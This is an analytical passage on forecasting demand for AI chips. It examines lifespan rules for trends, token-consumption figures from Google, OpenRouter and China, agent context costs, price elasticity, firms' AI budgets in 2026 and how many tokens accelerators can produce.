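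The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at nearly the same rule when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was an even chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's life, in which case it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. Under Gott's rule, something has a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting at least another Y times its present age. For a seven-year-old trend to last two more years, Y is 2/7 and the chance is 7/9, or 78 per cent, which leaves the 22 per cent chance that it ends sooner.

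Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, showed that Gott's rule depends on an unstated prior in which the probability of a lifespan T is proportional to 1/T². Learning something's age only rules out shorter lifespans, so the rest of the prediction comes from the prior. This prior suits only things with no typical lifespan. In Caves's example, the rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150, because it ignores how long people usually live.

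Chip booms have typical timescales, which can be estimated from how long factories take to build and how long past booms lasted. Applying the rule to the memory boom ignores this information. The rule is easier to defend for AI capabilities, which have no comparable record of past cycles.

The phrase "about as long again" is also ambiguous. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the average and median remaining life cannot both equal the present age. Alexander speaks of an average but calculates with the median. If seven more years is the average, the trend has an even chance of ending within 2.9 years and about a 40 per cent chance of ending within two, compared with 22 per cent if seven years is the median. That difference is large for a memory maker whose new factory opens in two years.

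Ord also gives the rule a better foundation than Gott's. Suppose something has a constant but unknown chance of ending each year, and every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. The longer it survives, the more likely its yearly chance of ending is low. The median version of the rule then holds approximately, even though the thing never becomes sturdier. This could justify some confidence in a trend that has outlived many predictions of its end.

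But Ord finds that the effect disappears if the chance of ending grows exponentially. This may be true of a trend that consumes exponentially growing amounts of money, electricity and chips, because each doubling brings it closer to whatever limits it. If so, its survival so far is weaker evidence that it will continue than the rule suggests.

### Exponentials with an end date

Unlike a fitted sigmoid, a plain exponential has no ceiling, so it is certain to fail eventually, though nobody knows when. If ChatGPT's weekly users kept growing at their 2026 rate, they would outnumber everyone on Earth in about five years. If chip sales kept growing each year by the factor that WSTS expects for 2026, they would exceed the annual output of the world economy in 2032. These calculations give the latest possible date for each slowdown, and the actual slowdown will come earlier.

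Defenders of exponentials reply that they use them only for the near future, where an exponential with one growth rate often predicts better than a sigmoid with a guessed ceiling. This is reasonable if the forecaster says how far ahead the trend should hold. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, complains that METR never stated what observation would make it give up its exponential. He proposes a model from research on financial bubbles that specifies in advance a period in which the pattern of growth must change. This model is easier to prove wrong, but its seven parameters make the identification problem worse, and Runchey admits that METR's series is too short to estimate them.

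How much the ceiling matters depends on how far ahead a forecast looks and how close the ceiling is. In the table below, the computing capacity that AI needs starts at 1 and is currently growing at a rate that would double it in a year.

| Ceiling | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Added in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times today's use | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
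| 30 times today's use | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The three forecasts are close together for the next year. By the third year, when a factory begun today might be selling chips, the capacity added under the lowest ceiling is about an eighth of that under the middle one. The difference between a ceiling of 30 and no ceiling is much smaller, so a forecaster making a three-year plan mostly needs to know whether the ceiling is nearby.

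Growth would normally start to slow before use reached its ceiling. If use followed a logistic curve with a limit of three times today's level, annual growth would already have slowed from 2.6 times two years ago to 2.2 times last year. If the limit were 30 times today's level, growth would have stayed at about 2.0 times in both years. Accurate usage data could reveal that difference, but not a limit that takes effect suddenly, such as customers reaching the end of their budgets or a power grid with no spare capacity.

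## How much each user consumes

The number of AI users can probably grow at most about threefold, so most further growth in demand has to come from each user consuming more. No large AI company publishes its tokens per user, but several publish their total tokens, so forecasters estimate the growth in usage per user by dividing the growth in tokens by the growth in users.

### What the token counts include

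Google has the longest series of monthly token totals. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives them as 9.7 trillion in spring 2024, 480 trillion a year later, 1,300 trillion in October 2025 and 3,200 trillion in May 2026. The total rose about fiftyfold in the first year and nearly sevenfold in the second. It covers all products that use Google's models, including the Gemini app, the AI summaries above search results and requests from other companies' software. It also includes Google's internal use, according to *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?* (Tunguz, 2025).

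Google counts tokens processed, which probably include both the text given to its models (input) and the text they generate (output). Most are input tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes eight input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, Google's models generated only about 130 million of the 1.2 billion tokens they processed each second.

The dates of the totals are also imprecise. Google announced the 1.3 quadrillion in October, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that the company reached this level "this summer", in a passage Thompson (2026) quotes. Tunguz used the announcement date to calculate that Google had been adding 107 trillion tokens a month since July, down from 250 trillion a month before that, and asked whether growth was slowing. If Google reached the total in August, it had added 320 trillion tokens in about a month and growth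 had not slowed. The starting date also affects the estimate of growth up to May 2026, which is 4.7 times a year from October or 3.3 times from August.

Google also reports each quarter how many tokens pass through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. This narrower figure rose from 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, according to Rijo.

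Microsoft counts only tokens that customers process through Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. It reported about 500 trillion for the year to June 2025, seven times as many as the year before. Matsuoka puts the growth in early 2026 at roughly 30 per cent a quarter, a rate that would multiply usage by 2.9 over a year. That rate may apply only to the largest customers, more than 300 of which were on track to process over a trillion tokens each.

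OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can reach many companies' models through one interface. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that its weekly volume rose 46-fold, from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, compares weeks just before these and finds a 29-fold rise, from 7.18 trillion to 210 trillion tokens. The result depends that much on the starting week. 刘 points out that the count leaves out requests sent directly to model makers or other cloud platforms, models that firms run on their own computers, and consumer apps.

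China's National Data Bureau reported 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024. The state broadcaster CGTN reports that ByteDance's assistant Doubao was processing more than 120 trillion a day that month, which would leave at most a seventh of the national total for all other services. Either the official count missed some traffic or the two figures use different definitions. The national figure passed 500 trillion a day in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Growth alone is unlikely to explain a 3.6-fold rise in three months, and a wider definition may account for part of it. At 500 trillion a day, China would process 45 quadrillion tokens a quarter, more than the 40 quadrillion that Epoch AI cited in May as an estimate for all providers worldwide. A government-backed report on the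 Chinese internet still used the March figure in November, according to the news article *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026).

| Count | What it covers | Latest figure | Tokens per day | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | Apps, search summaries, API, internal use | 3.2 quadrillion a month, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 6.7 times in a year |
| Google API | Requests from customers' software | Nearly 32 billion a minute, third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | 4.6 times in a year |
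| OpenRouter | Requests through one marketplace | 250 trillion a week, November 2026 | 36 trillion | 29 to 46 times in a year |
| Microsoft Foundry | Cloud customers | 500 trillion a year, to June 2025 | 1.4 trillion | 7 times in a year |
| China | National total, definition unclear | Over 500 trillion a day, June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | 3.6 times in three months |

These rows can't be added up, because a developer who reaches Google's API through OpenRouter adds to each of the first three. The amount of text in a token also varies. CGTN reports that Chinese text takes 11 to 64 per cent more tokens than English on Claude and GPT models.

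### Dividing tokens by users

The table below divides growth in tokens by growth in users for three pairs of counts.

| Tokens | Growth | Users | Growth | Implied growth per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7 times | ChatGPT, weekly, February 2025 to February 2026 | 2.25 times | 3.0 times |
| Google, all products, October 2025 to May 2026 | 2.5 times | Gemini app, monthly, same months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times (2.7 a year) |
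| Google API, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6 times | Gemini app, monthly, same quarters | 1.5 times | 3.0 times |

In all three rows, each user's consumption appears to roughly triple in a year. In the first row, 1.6 of the 2.7 doublings in tokens came from higher consumption per user and 1.2 from new users (the figures don't add up because of rounding).

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of them matches tokens to the people who caused them. The first row divides Google's tokens by the number of ChatGPT users, who add nothing to Google's count. The other rows use only Google's figures, but its API customers are mostly developers and firms, and Google doesn't count the people who use their products. Google's total also includes summaries shown to more than 2 billion users of its search engine, many of whom never open the Gemini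 app. If that audience hardly grew in the year to May 2026, tokens per user rose by nearly the full 6.7 times. Annual growth per user is therefore somewhere between about 3 and 7 times, and the lower end looks firm only because every row uses the same kind of user count.

*Libro azul de Wuzhen* cites a China Internet Network Information Center report that China had more than 700 million generative AI users at the end of June. Dividing 500 trillion tokens a day among them gives about 700,000 each, or more than 500,000 English words. Thompson estimates that a person speaks and writes about 16,000 words a day. Most of those tokens must therefore come from software that works on people's behalf, from businesses, or from images and video. A ten-second video clip takes about 350,000 tokens, by Matsuoka's figures, so two clips would use up the daily average.

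### Why consumption per user rises

People write longer requests as they get used to AI. Queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times as long as ordinary searches, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. The extra words add little by themselves, since a four-word search would grow to only twelve words. The documents, web pages and earlier messages sent with the question add far more. Epoch AI cites averages of about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens for requests on OpenRouter, and about 25,000 input tokens for requests from coding agents.

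Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users see few or none of them. A one-line question with a one-line reply may generate thousands of tokens in between. Thompson puts the increase at 10 to 40 times per query. The increase happens once for each person who switches to such a model, and it can't repeat every year unless the chains of reasoning keep getting longer.

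Agents raise consumption most. An agent is a program that uses a model repeatedly to finish a task, for example by reading files, editing code and running tests. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program sends it the whole history at each step. Suppose an agent begins with c tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds a tokens to the history. Over n steps the model reads:

- tokens read = n × c + a × n(n − 1)/2

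With c = 10,000 and a = 1,000, a task of 50 steps adds only 50,000 tokens of new material, but the model reads 1.7 million. Doubling the steps to 100 raises the total read to nearly 6 million, 3.4 times as many. Providers can store the model's work on the repeated part, so rereading it takes much less computing than a first reading, but both usually count the same in token totals.

Published estimates fit this arithmetic. CGTN estimates that coding agents consume 10 to 50 times as much as ordinary chat. On OpenRouter, agents sent 79 per cent of tokens in November 2026, up from 19 per cent in December 2025. Combined with the weekly totals, these shares imply that tokens from agents grew about 190-fold in a year and all other tokens grew 12-fold.

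A small group of heavy users can move the average. If 990 of 1,000 people chat with an assistant and use 10,000 tokens a day each, while the other 10 run agents that use 5 million each, the agents account for 83 per cent of the roughly 60 million tokens. If 10 more people switch from chat to agents, total consumption rises by 83 per cent, but an adoption curve wouldn't show the increase because the number of users hasn't changed. The Gallup surveys of American workers point to such a shift, since daily use grew much faster than occasional use.

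### The heaviest users

The most detailed figures for individual use come from technology companies, whose engineers adopted agents early. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At the price of Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens, along with the 125 million input tokens that Epoch AI assumes go with them. With Kimi K2.6, a cheaper Chinese model, $300 buys about 25 million output tokens. How much of the $300 engineers actually spend is unknown.

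Meta's 85,000 employees actually consumed 60 trillion tokens in one month in spring 2026, or about 700 million each. That is 23 million a day per employee, more than 30 times the Chinese average per user. Epoch AI estimates that about 1 million of the 23 million were output tokens. Use varied widely because some staff write no code. Thompson lists one OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, equal to 1 per cent of the consumption of Meta's entire workforce.

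Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the past year. Meta's staff used 60 trillion in a month. If other large firms came close to Meta's level, demand would rise greatly even with no new users.

There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47 per cent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. Epoch AI calculates that if all of those daily users consumed as much as Meta's staff do or Apple's allowance permits, they would need between 10 trillion and 350 trillion output tokens a day. That 35-fold range is a poor basis for ordering chips. The calculation also depends on other employers paying what Apple and Meta pay, though both are among the richest companies in the world and Meta develops AI itself.

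### Matsuoka's case that the counts overstate demand

Matsuoka, of Japan's RIKEN research institute, argues that published token counts overstate demand. He puts measured growth at a factor of 4 to 7 a year and thinks underlying demand is growing by a factor of only 2 to 3. He gives five reasons, some more convincing than others.

Matsuoka argues that much of Google's total comes from AI summaries that the company adds to search results and office software whether or not users ask for them. Customers' software requests the API tokens, so the API figures allow a partial test of this claim. If Google's total includes API traffic, as seems likely, the API accounted for about 23 per cent of it in autumn 2025 and between 22 and 30 per cent in May 2026. Everything else, including the summaries, grew no faster than the API. Leaving out the summaries would make Google's total much smaller but would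 barely change its growth. Unwanted summaries still use chips, but the demand they create is less secure because Google can remove them at any time.

He also objects that OpenRouter's growth includes developers who previously sent their requests straight to model makers. The growth rates support this objection. OpenRouter grew at least 29-fold in a year in which Google's API grew 4.6-fold, and nothing suggests that the whole market grew nearly as fast as OpenRouter. Google's figures may also overstate the market's growth, though by less, because Gemini appears to be winning users from ChatGPT. Rijo cites estimates from the research firm Comscore that Gemini's share of American prompts to seven assistants rose from 17 per cent in January 2026 to 30 per cent in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 per cent.

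The effect of subsidised prices on volume is harder to assess. Matsuoka thinks a meaningful share of Chinese volume exists only because companies sell tokens below cost. Chinese model makers do compete on price, and several sold tokens at discounts of up to 50 per cent during November's Double 11 shopping festival, according to Wang and Ma (2026), in *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time*. But a low price can still be profitable if the model is cheap to run. Matsuoka himself reports that large cloud companies earn operating margins above 33 per cent on openly available models, the kind that dominates the cheap end of the market. Without knowing the companies' costs, outsiders can't tell how much of the volume would disappear at unsubsidised prices.

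He calls agents' rereading of their context largely redundant and expects firms to cut it first, now that many have begun to budget their tokens. The formula above supports his view that agents reread a lot, which makes token counts a poor measure of work done. But the rereading isn't necessarily waste, because an agent without its earlier steps may repeat mistakes or lose its original instructions. Software can shorten the history somewhat, and this saves more tokens on longer tasks.

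The last reason is that agents became common only in early 2026, so growth rates from that spring may describe the steepest part of an S-curve, and companies tend to publish token counts when the numbers are impressive. However, nobody can identify the steepest part of a curve while still on it. Selective publication is a real concern for Google's monthly total, which appears at irregular intervals and was last updated in May. It is less of a concern for the API figure, which Google has reported every quarter for a year.

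Matsuoka doesn't show how he gets from these reasons to 2 to 3 times a year, so the range is a judgement. Some omissions have the opposite effect, as neither Google's count nor OpenRouter's includes the use of models that people run on their own phones, laptops and servers. He expects this use to grow, and it also needs chips, although the hyperscalers don't buy them.

### Token growth since mid-2026

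In July, Matsuoka believed that firms had just switched from using as many tokens as possible to using as few as possible, and he regarded even his adjusted range as an upper limit until two quarters of new data came in. Growth at Google did not slow in the first of those quarters. Its API traffic rose 40 per cent between the second and third quarters, from 22 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, after rising 38 per cent in the previous quarter. At that pace, traffic would reach 3.8 times its current level in a year. Demand may have been higher still, since Pichai had said in July that Google was short of computing capacity.

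OpenRouter's volume rose from just over 31 trillion tokens a week in late May to 127 trillion in the second week of September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, gives 172 trillion for early October. The late-November figure of 250 trillion is eight times the level in May. Much of the increase went to inexpensive models. One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week that 刘 describes, though American models still led in spending. Small, cheap models need less computing per token than large ones, which is another reason an eightfold rise in tokens may not mean an eightfold rise in demand for chips.

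China has published no clear update since June. State television was still quoting "above 500 trillion" tokens a day in mid-November, according to Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026). Google has not updated its monthly total either, but if the API still made up 22 to 30 per cent of it, the total was between 4.6 and 6.3 quadrillion tokens by the third quarter.

Google's API is the best of these series for forecasting because it is regular and contains no search summaries. Its growth is just below the range Matsuoka measured and well above his adjusted range. Google's gains from competitors could explain some of the gap with the adjusted range, which may still prove right for 2027. Over three years, tokens would grow 8- to 27-fold at his adjusted rates and 64- to 343-fold at his measured rates. If use quadruples each year, it rises tenfold in 20 months, before a memory factory begun today could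 open. If it doubles each year, the same rise takes 40 months.

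## What limits use: price, budgets and human time

The time people have to read AI output and the money firms have to spend on it could limit growth in usage per person. The price of tokens determines how much usage that money buys.

### Reading time and the tasks worth doing

An adult reads roughly 250 words a minute. Someone who spent four hours a day reading AI output would read 60,000 words, or about 80,000 tokens. If all eight billion people did this, they would read about 19 quadrillion tokens a month.

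China's official count alone implies 15 quadrillion tokens a month. Most of these are input tokens, but if people had to read them all, the world would be close to the limit set by reading time. At Epoch AI's ratio of eight input tokens to one output token, each of China's 700 million users accounts for an average of about 79,000 output tokens a day. Reading those would take four hours a day, which few people can be doing, so if the ratio is roughly right, much of what models write already goes unread.

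*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reaches a similar result from electricity supply. It estimates that the world used about 125 tokens per person per day in mid-2024, roughly a paragraph. Under a high projection, AI in the United States would use enough electricity in 2028 to generate 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, nearly three times the reading limit. This assumes 2024 efficiency and no electricity for training.

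Agents are the main reason use can pass the reading limit. The 50-step agent task in the previous section processes about 1.7 million tokens. If it ends in a 500-token report, the user reads one token for every 3,400 that the model processes. If thinking of each task and checking the result takes the user 15 minutes, one person can run 32 such tasks in an eight-hour day and use about 55 million tokens, more than twice the daily average for Meta's staff. If it takes five minutes, token use triples. Human time still limits agent use, but the limit rises as people trust agents to work with less supervision.

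Agents' token consumption is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens each task takes. Litowitz and colleagues argue that the number of tasks will depend on knowing which questions are worth asking, which computing power alone can't settle. Vincent Gusdorf, who analyses AI at the credit-rating agency Moody's, made a similar point in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026): "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI." Anthropic (2026) found that more valuable work takes more tokens per output, so consumption should rise as agents take on more important work. Forecasters can't look up a ceiling for either quantity, but a firm has no reason to spend more on tokens than the work is worth.

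### How a price cut affects spending

Price elasticity, written e here, is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each one per cent change in price. If e stays constant, a tenfold price cut has these effects:

- tokens bought = 10^e × tokens bought before
- spending = 10^(e − 1) × spending before

| Elasticity | Tokens after a tenfold price cut | Spending after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
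| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 0.50 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times | 3.2 times |

When prices fall, spending rises only if the price elasticity of demand exceeds 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrencies that reward useful computation, states this condition formally and predicts that AI will meet it, but does not estimate the elasticity.

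In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons described how James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for the same work, yet Britain's coal consumption soared because steam power became worth using in industries that had never used it. Economists call any extra use that follows a gain in efficiency a rebound, and a rebound large enough to raise total consumption the Jevons paradox. If software halves the computing per token and people then use 40 per cent more tokens, total computing falls by 30 per cent instead of 50. If they use 150 per cent more, it rises by 25 per cent.

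The effect on chip demand also depends on why the price fell. If tokens cost a tenth as much because each needs a tenth of the computing, chip demand rises only if the price elasticity of token demand exceeds 1. If the seller has accepted a lower profit margin, each token needs as much computing as before, and chip demand rises at any elasticity above zero. A forecaster who treats every price cut as an efficiency gain will therefore underestimate the effect of a price war on chip demand.

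### What the estimates show

Most estimates of price elasticity for language models use data from OpenRouter, which publishes prices and token counts for hundreds of models. These estimates range from almost zero to slightly above 1, depending on what the researchers compare.

The simplest way to estimate how price affects use is to compare the two across models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But expensive models are usually better, so this comparison mixes buyers' response to price with their willingness to pay for quality. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, whose developers don't release them for others to run, accounted for 80 per cent of tokens on average despite costing six times as much as open ones.

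*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality in 11,004 weekly observations of paid models between February 2024 and May 2026. Among models of similar ability and speed, a 1 per cent lower price went with about 0.7 per cent more tokens, with a plausible range of roughly 0.3 to 1.1 per cent. The true figure may well be higher, because benchmarks don't capture some advantages of expensive models. Zhang and colleagues also note that their estimate conflicts with sellers charging the most profitable price, because a seller facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more by raising its price and serving fewer tokens.

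*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the quality problem by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices, using 32,539 combinations of host, model and day. The estimated price elasticity was 0.55 without controlling for differences between models and 1.08 with that control. Also controlling for lasting differences between hosts gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5.

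An elasticity above 1 between hosts doesn't mean that cheaper tokens raise total spending. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts, and the market as a whole may barely grow. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore think that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller and that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They don't rule one out in the long run, since firms need time to decide what to use AI for.

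OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 also show that demand for one model can respond to price differently from demand across the market. The company discounted two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, from 27 July to 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but 1.1-fold for Sol, which kept its list price. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI also cut Luna's list price by 80 per cent on 30 July. If that was the whole reduction, Luna's price elasticity was about 1.6; if the total reduction was larger, the elasticity was lower. But most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other developers, whose customers would have bought tokens anyway.

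OpenRouter reported that average daily use of the two models was higher after the discounts than during them, mostly because of a few very large users. This is consistent with demand responding more to price over time, but Luna's lower list price remained in force, and a few large users are weak evidence of how other users respond.

Cloud computing has a longer record. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, when renting computers was still new. More recent studies of cloud servers found elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. The studies used different methods, but a decline would make sense, because the customers who could easily do more or less computing came early and many later ones run systems they can't switch off. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, assumes, without estimating it, that the same will happen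 with AI as firms build it into their products.

Together, the estimates suggest a short-run price elasticity below 1 for the market as a whole. Large firms with negotiated contracts probably respond even less to price than OpenRouter's customers, who can change models by editing one line of code.

### Why spending rises anyway

Spending has nevertheless grown. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox. The rise in spending doesn't prove that lower prices caused it, because models also improved and agents spread in the same period.

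Judging by Zhang and colleagues' figures, falling prices seem to explain only a small part of the growth. The price of a given level of capability fell by 71 per cent a year. With an elasticity of 0.7, that alone would have cut spending by about 31 per cent a year. But revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17 per cent a year, since they used most of the savings to buy better models. Prices have risen at the top of the market. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5, according to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*.

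Most of the growth must therefore have come from new customers, more capable models and agents. A forecaster who projects demand by applying an elasticity to falling prices will miss these changes, and one who attributes past growth to price will overestimate the effect of the next price cut.

The rebound also fails when tokens are only a small part of what a task costs. Suppose a firm uses AI to check contracts, and each check takes $2 of tokens and $20 of a lawyer's time. A tenfold fall in token prices lowers the cost of a check from $22 to $20.20. Even with an elasticity of 2 with respect to total cost, the number of checks rises by only 19 per cent, and spending on tokens falls by 88 per cent. If the firm trusts the AI enough to do without the lawyer, the same price cut lowers the cost of a check from $2 to $0.20. At the same elasticity, the number of checks then rises a hundredfold and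 token spending tenfold.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) considers whether cheap AI will lead organisations to evaluate far more of their work by machine. It gives other conditions under which use may hardly rise. An organisation may have little left to evaluate, the extra evaluations may be worth little, or the law or professional rules may require a person to decide. The rebound can also be partial, with routine checks becoming abundant while difficult ones stay scarce.

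### Budgets in 2026

In early 2026 some technology companies encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens.

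High AI bills then led some companies to limit spending. Uber used up its AI budget in four months and capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. One unnamed company reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. By June, Amazon and Meta had abandoned their leaderboards. That month, PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) described firms moving to Chinese models to control costs.

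The cuts continued in the autumn. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* that Apple lowered the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 in October. AT&T cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56 per cent by sending requests to cheaper models, and it wants open models to handle 60 to 70 per cent of its use, up from 40 per cent.

When a budget limits how many tokens employees can use, cheaper tokens let them use more but leave spending unchanged, as would happen with a price elasticity of exactly 1. At the prices Epoch AI used, a firm that switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Kimi K2.6 to stay within its budget could report five times as many tokens without spending more.

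Budgets also give forecasters a rough ceiling on spending. If all 30 million of the world's software engineers spent up to Uber's cap, or $18,000 a year each, they would pay $540 billion a year for tokens. This is an extreme case, since many engineers earn less than $18,000 a year. Even so, the total is slightly less than the roughly $570 billion that Gartner's August forecast implies for AI data-centre chips in 2026, and token revenue also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff. Unless the caps rise a great deal, other workers, consumers and advertisers would have to provide the rest of the money for chip purchases at this level.

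### The turn to fewer tokens

Matsuoka sees such cuts as part of a switch from maximising to minimising tokens, which he dates to the second quarter of 2026. He says firms metered use, shortened the context they sent to models and routed simple requests to cheap ones. He cites a survey in which about 60 per cent of enterprises said they were restraining AI spending, and claims that tokens per request collapsed among corporate users.

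He treats the change as a gain in efficiency, which can coexist with growing demand. If firms halve the tokens in each task and run three times as many tasks, total token use still rises by half. Matsuoka acknowledged in July that there were only weeks of evidence and that OpenRouter's volume was still accelerating.

Later data support Matsuoka on costs but not on tokens per request. The average coding-agent request on OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, according to Zhang and colleagues. Firms did move to cheaper models, as Matsuoka expected. By his figures, the share of OpenRouter requests going to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens rose from 18 per cent in January to 41 per cent in June.

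The request data have two weaknesses as a test of his claim. They leave out the large firms that Matsuoka describes, which usually buy under negotiated contracts. They also measure requests rather than tasks, so an agent that finishes its work in fewer but longer requests would raise the average even if it used fewer tokens overall.

*Elastic Expectations*, by the trading firm Citadel Securities, shows spending data from the payments company Ramp that cover some of these firms. Among the 1 per cent of firms that spent most on AI per employee, spending per employee rose by nearly 50 per cent in July alone, a month after the reports of cutbacks. This doesn't rule out restraint elsewhere, because firms that cut back can drop out of the group.

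Matsuoka's warning sign of a crash is two consecutive quarters in which token use grows less than about 1.7 times a year while the best models become cheaper. Use of Google's API grew at an annual rate of about 3.8 times in the third quarter, and the best models became more expensive. So far, the firms that overspent in 2026 have mostly capped their heaviest users and changed models partway through the budget year. Their 2027 budgets will be the first they set after a full year of agent bills.

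## From tokens to accelerators

Firms that budget for AI count tokens, but chip makers need to know how many accelerators those tokens require, and there is no fixed conversion rate. According to Epoch AI, an average Nvidia Blackwell chip running one particular model can generate about 5,900 tokens a second for short requests and about 150 for very long ones.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

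A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the accelerator can load the model's parameters from memory once and apply them to the whole prompt. It does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it loads, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

In the second stage, called decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each token requires reading all the parameters again, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

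During prefill, the model saves a set of numbers for each prompt token in the KV cache (for "keys and values"), so it does not have to process the prompt again. During decode, the chip has to read a user's whole cache for every new token, so a longer prompt slows decode as well as prefill.

### Epoch AI's estimate of world capacity

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. It assumed that every GB200 and GB300, the main Blackwell products, sold by the end of 2025 was serving Kimi K2.6, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These 3.4 million chips, which work in racks of 72, provide about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

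Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The memory in a GB200 rack delivers 576,000 gigabytes a second, so reading the whole model once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each token uses only 32 billion of the parameters, but different tokens use different ones, so a rack serving many users has to read nearly all of them.

If B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, serving them all takes:

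- arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds
- memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Most of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the parameters a thousand times, which takes the same time however many users share the reads. The 0.5 is the time to read one user's cache a thousand times. While memory speed limits how fast the rack writes one group's answers, its idle arithmetic units can process the next group's prompts. Each group therefore takes only as long as the slower of these two steps.

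With 100 users, memory takes 0.919 seconds and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, memory and arithmetic each take 1.3 seconds and output reaches 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits output, so adding users slows everyone's answers without producing more tokens per second.

Most providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This can triple decoding speed, but only while memory is the limit. Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which includes speculative decoding, gives a little over 600,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack.

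Real systems fall short of their rated speeds, so Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. The runs came from InferenceX, a benchmark that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis maintains. The model matched the runs best when it assumed that the chips reached 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These assumptions lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second per rack.

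| Request | Output tokens per second, all 3.4 million chips | Output per chip | All tokens per second, including prompts |
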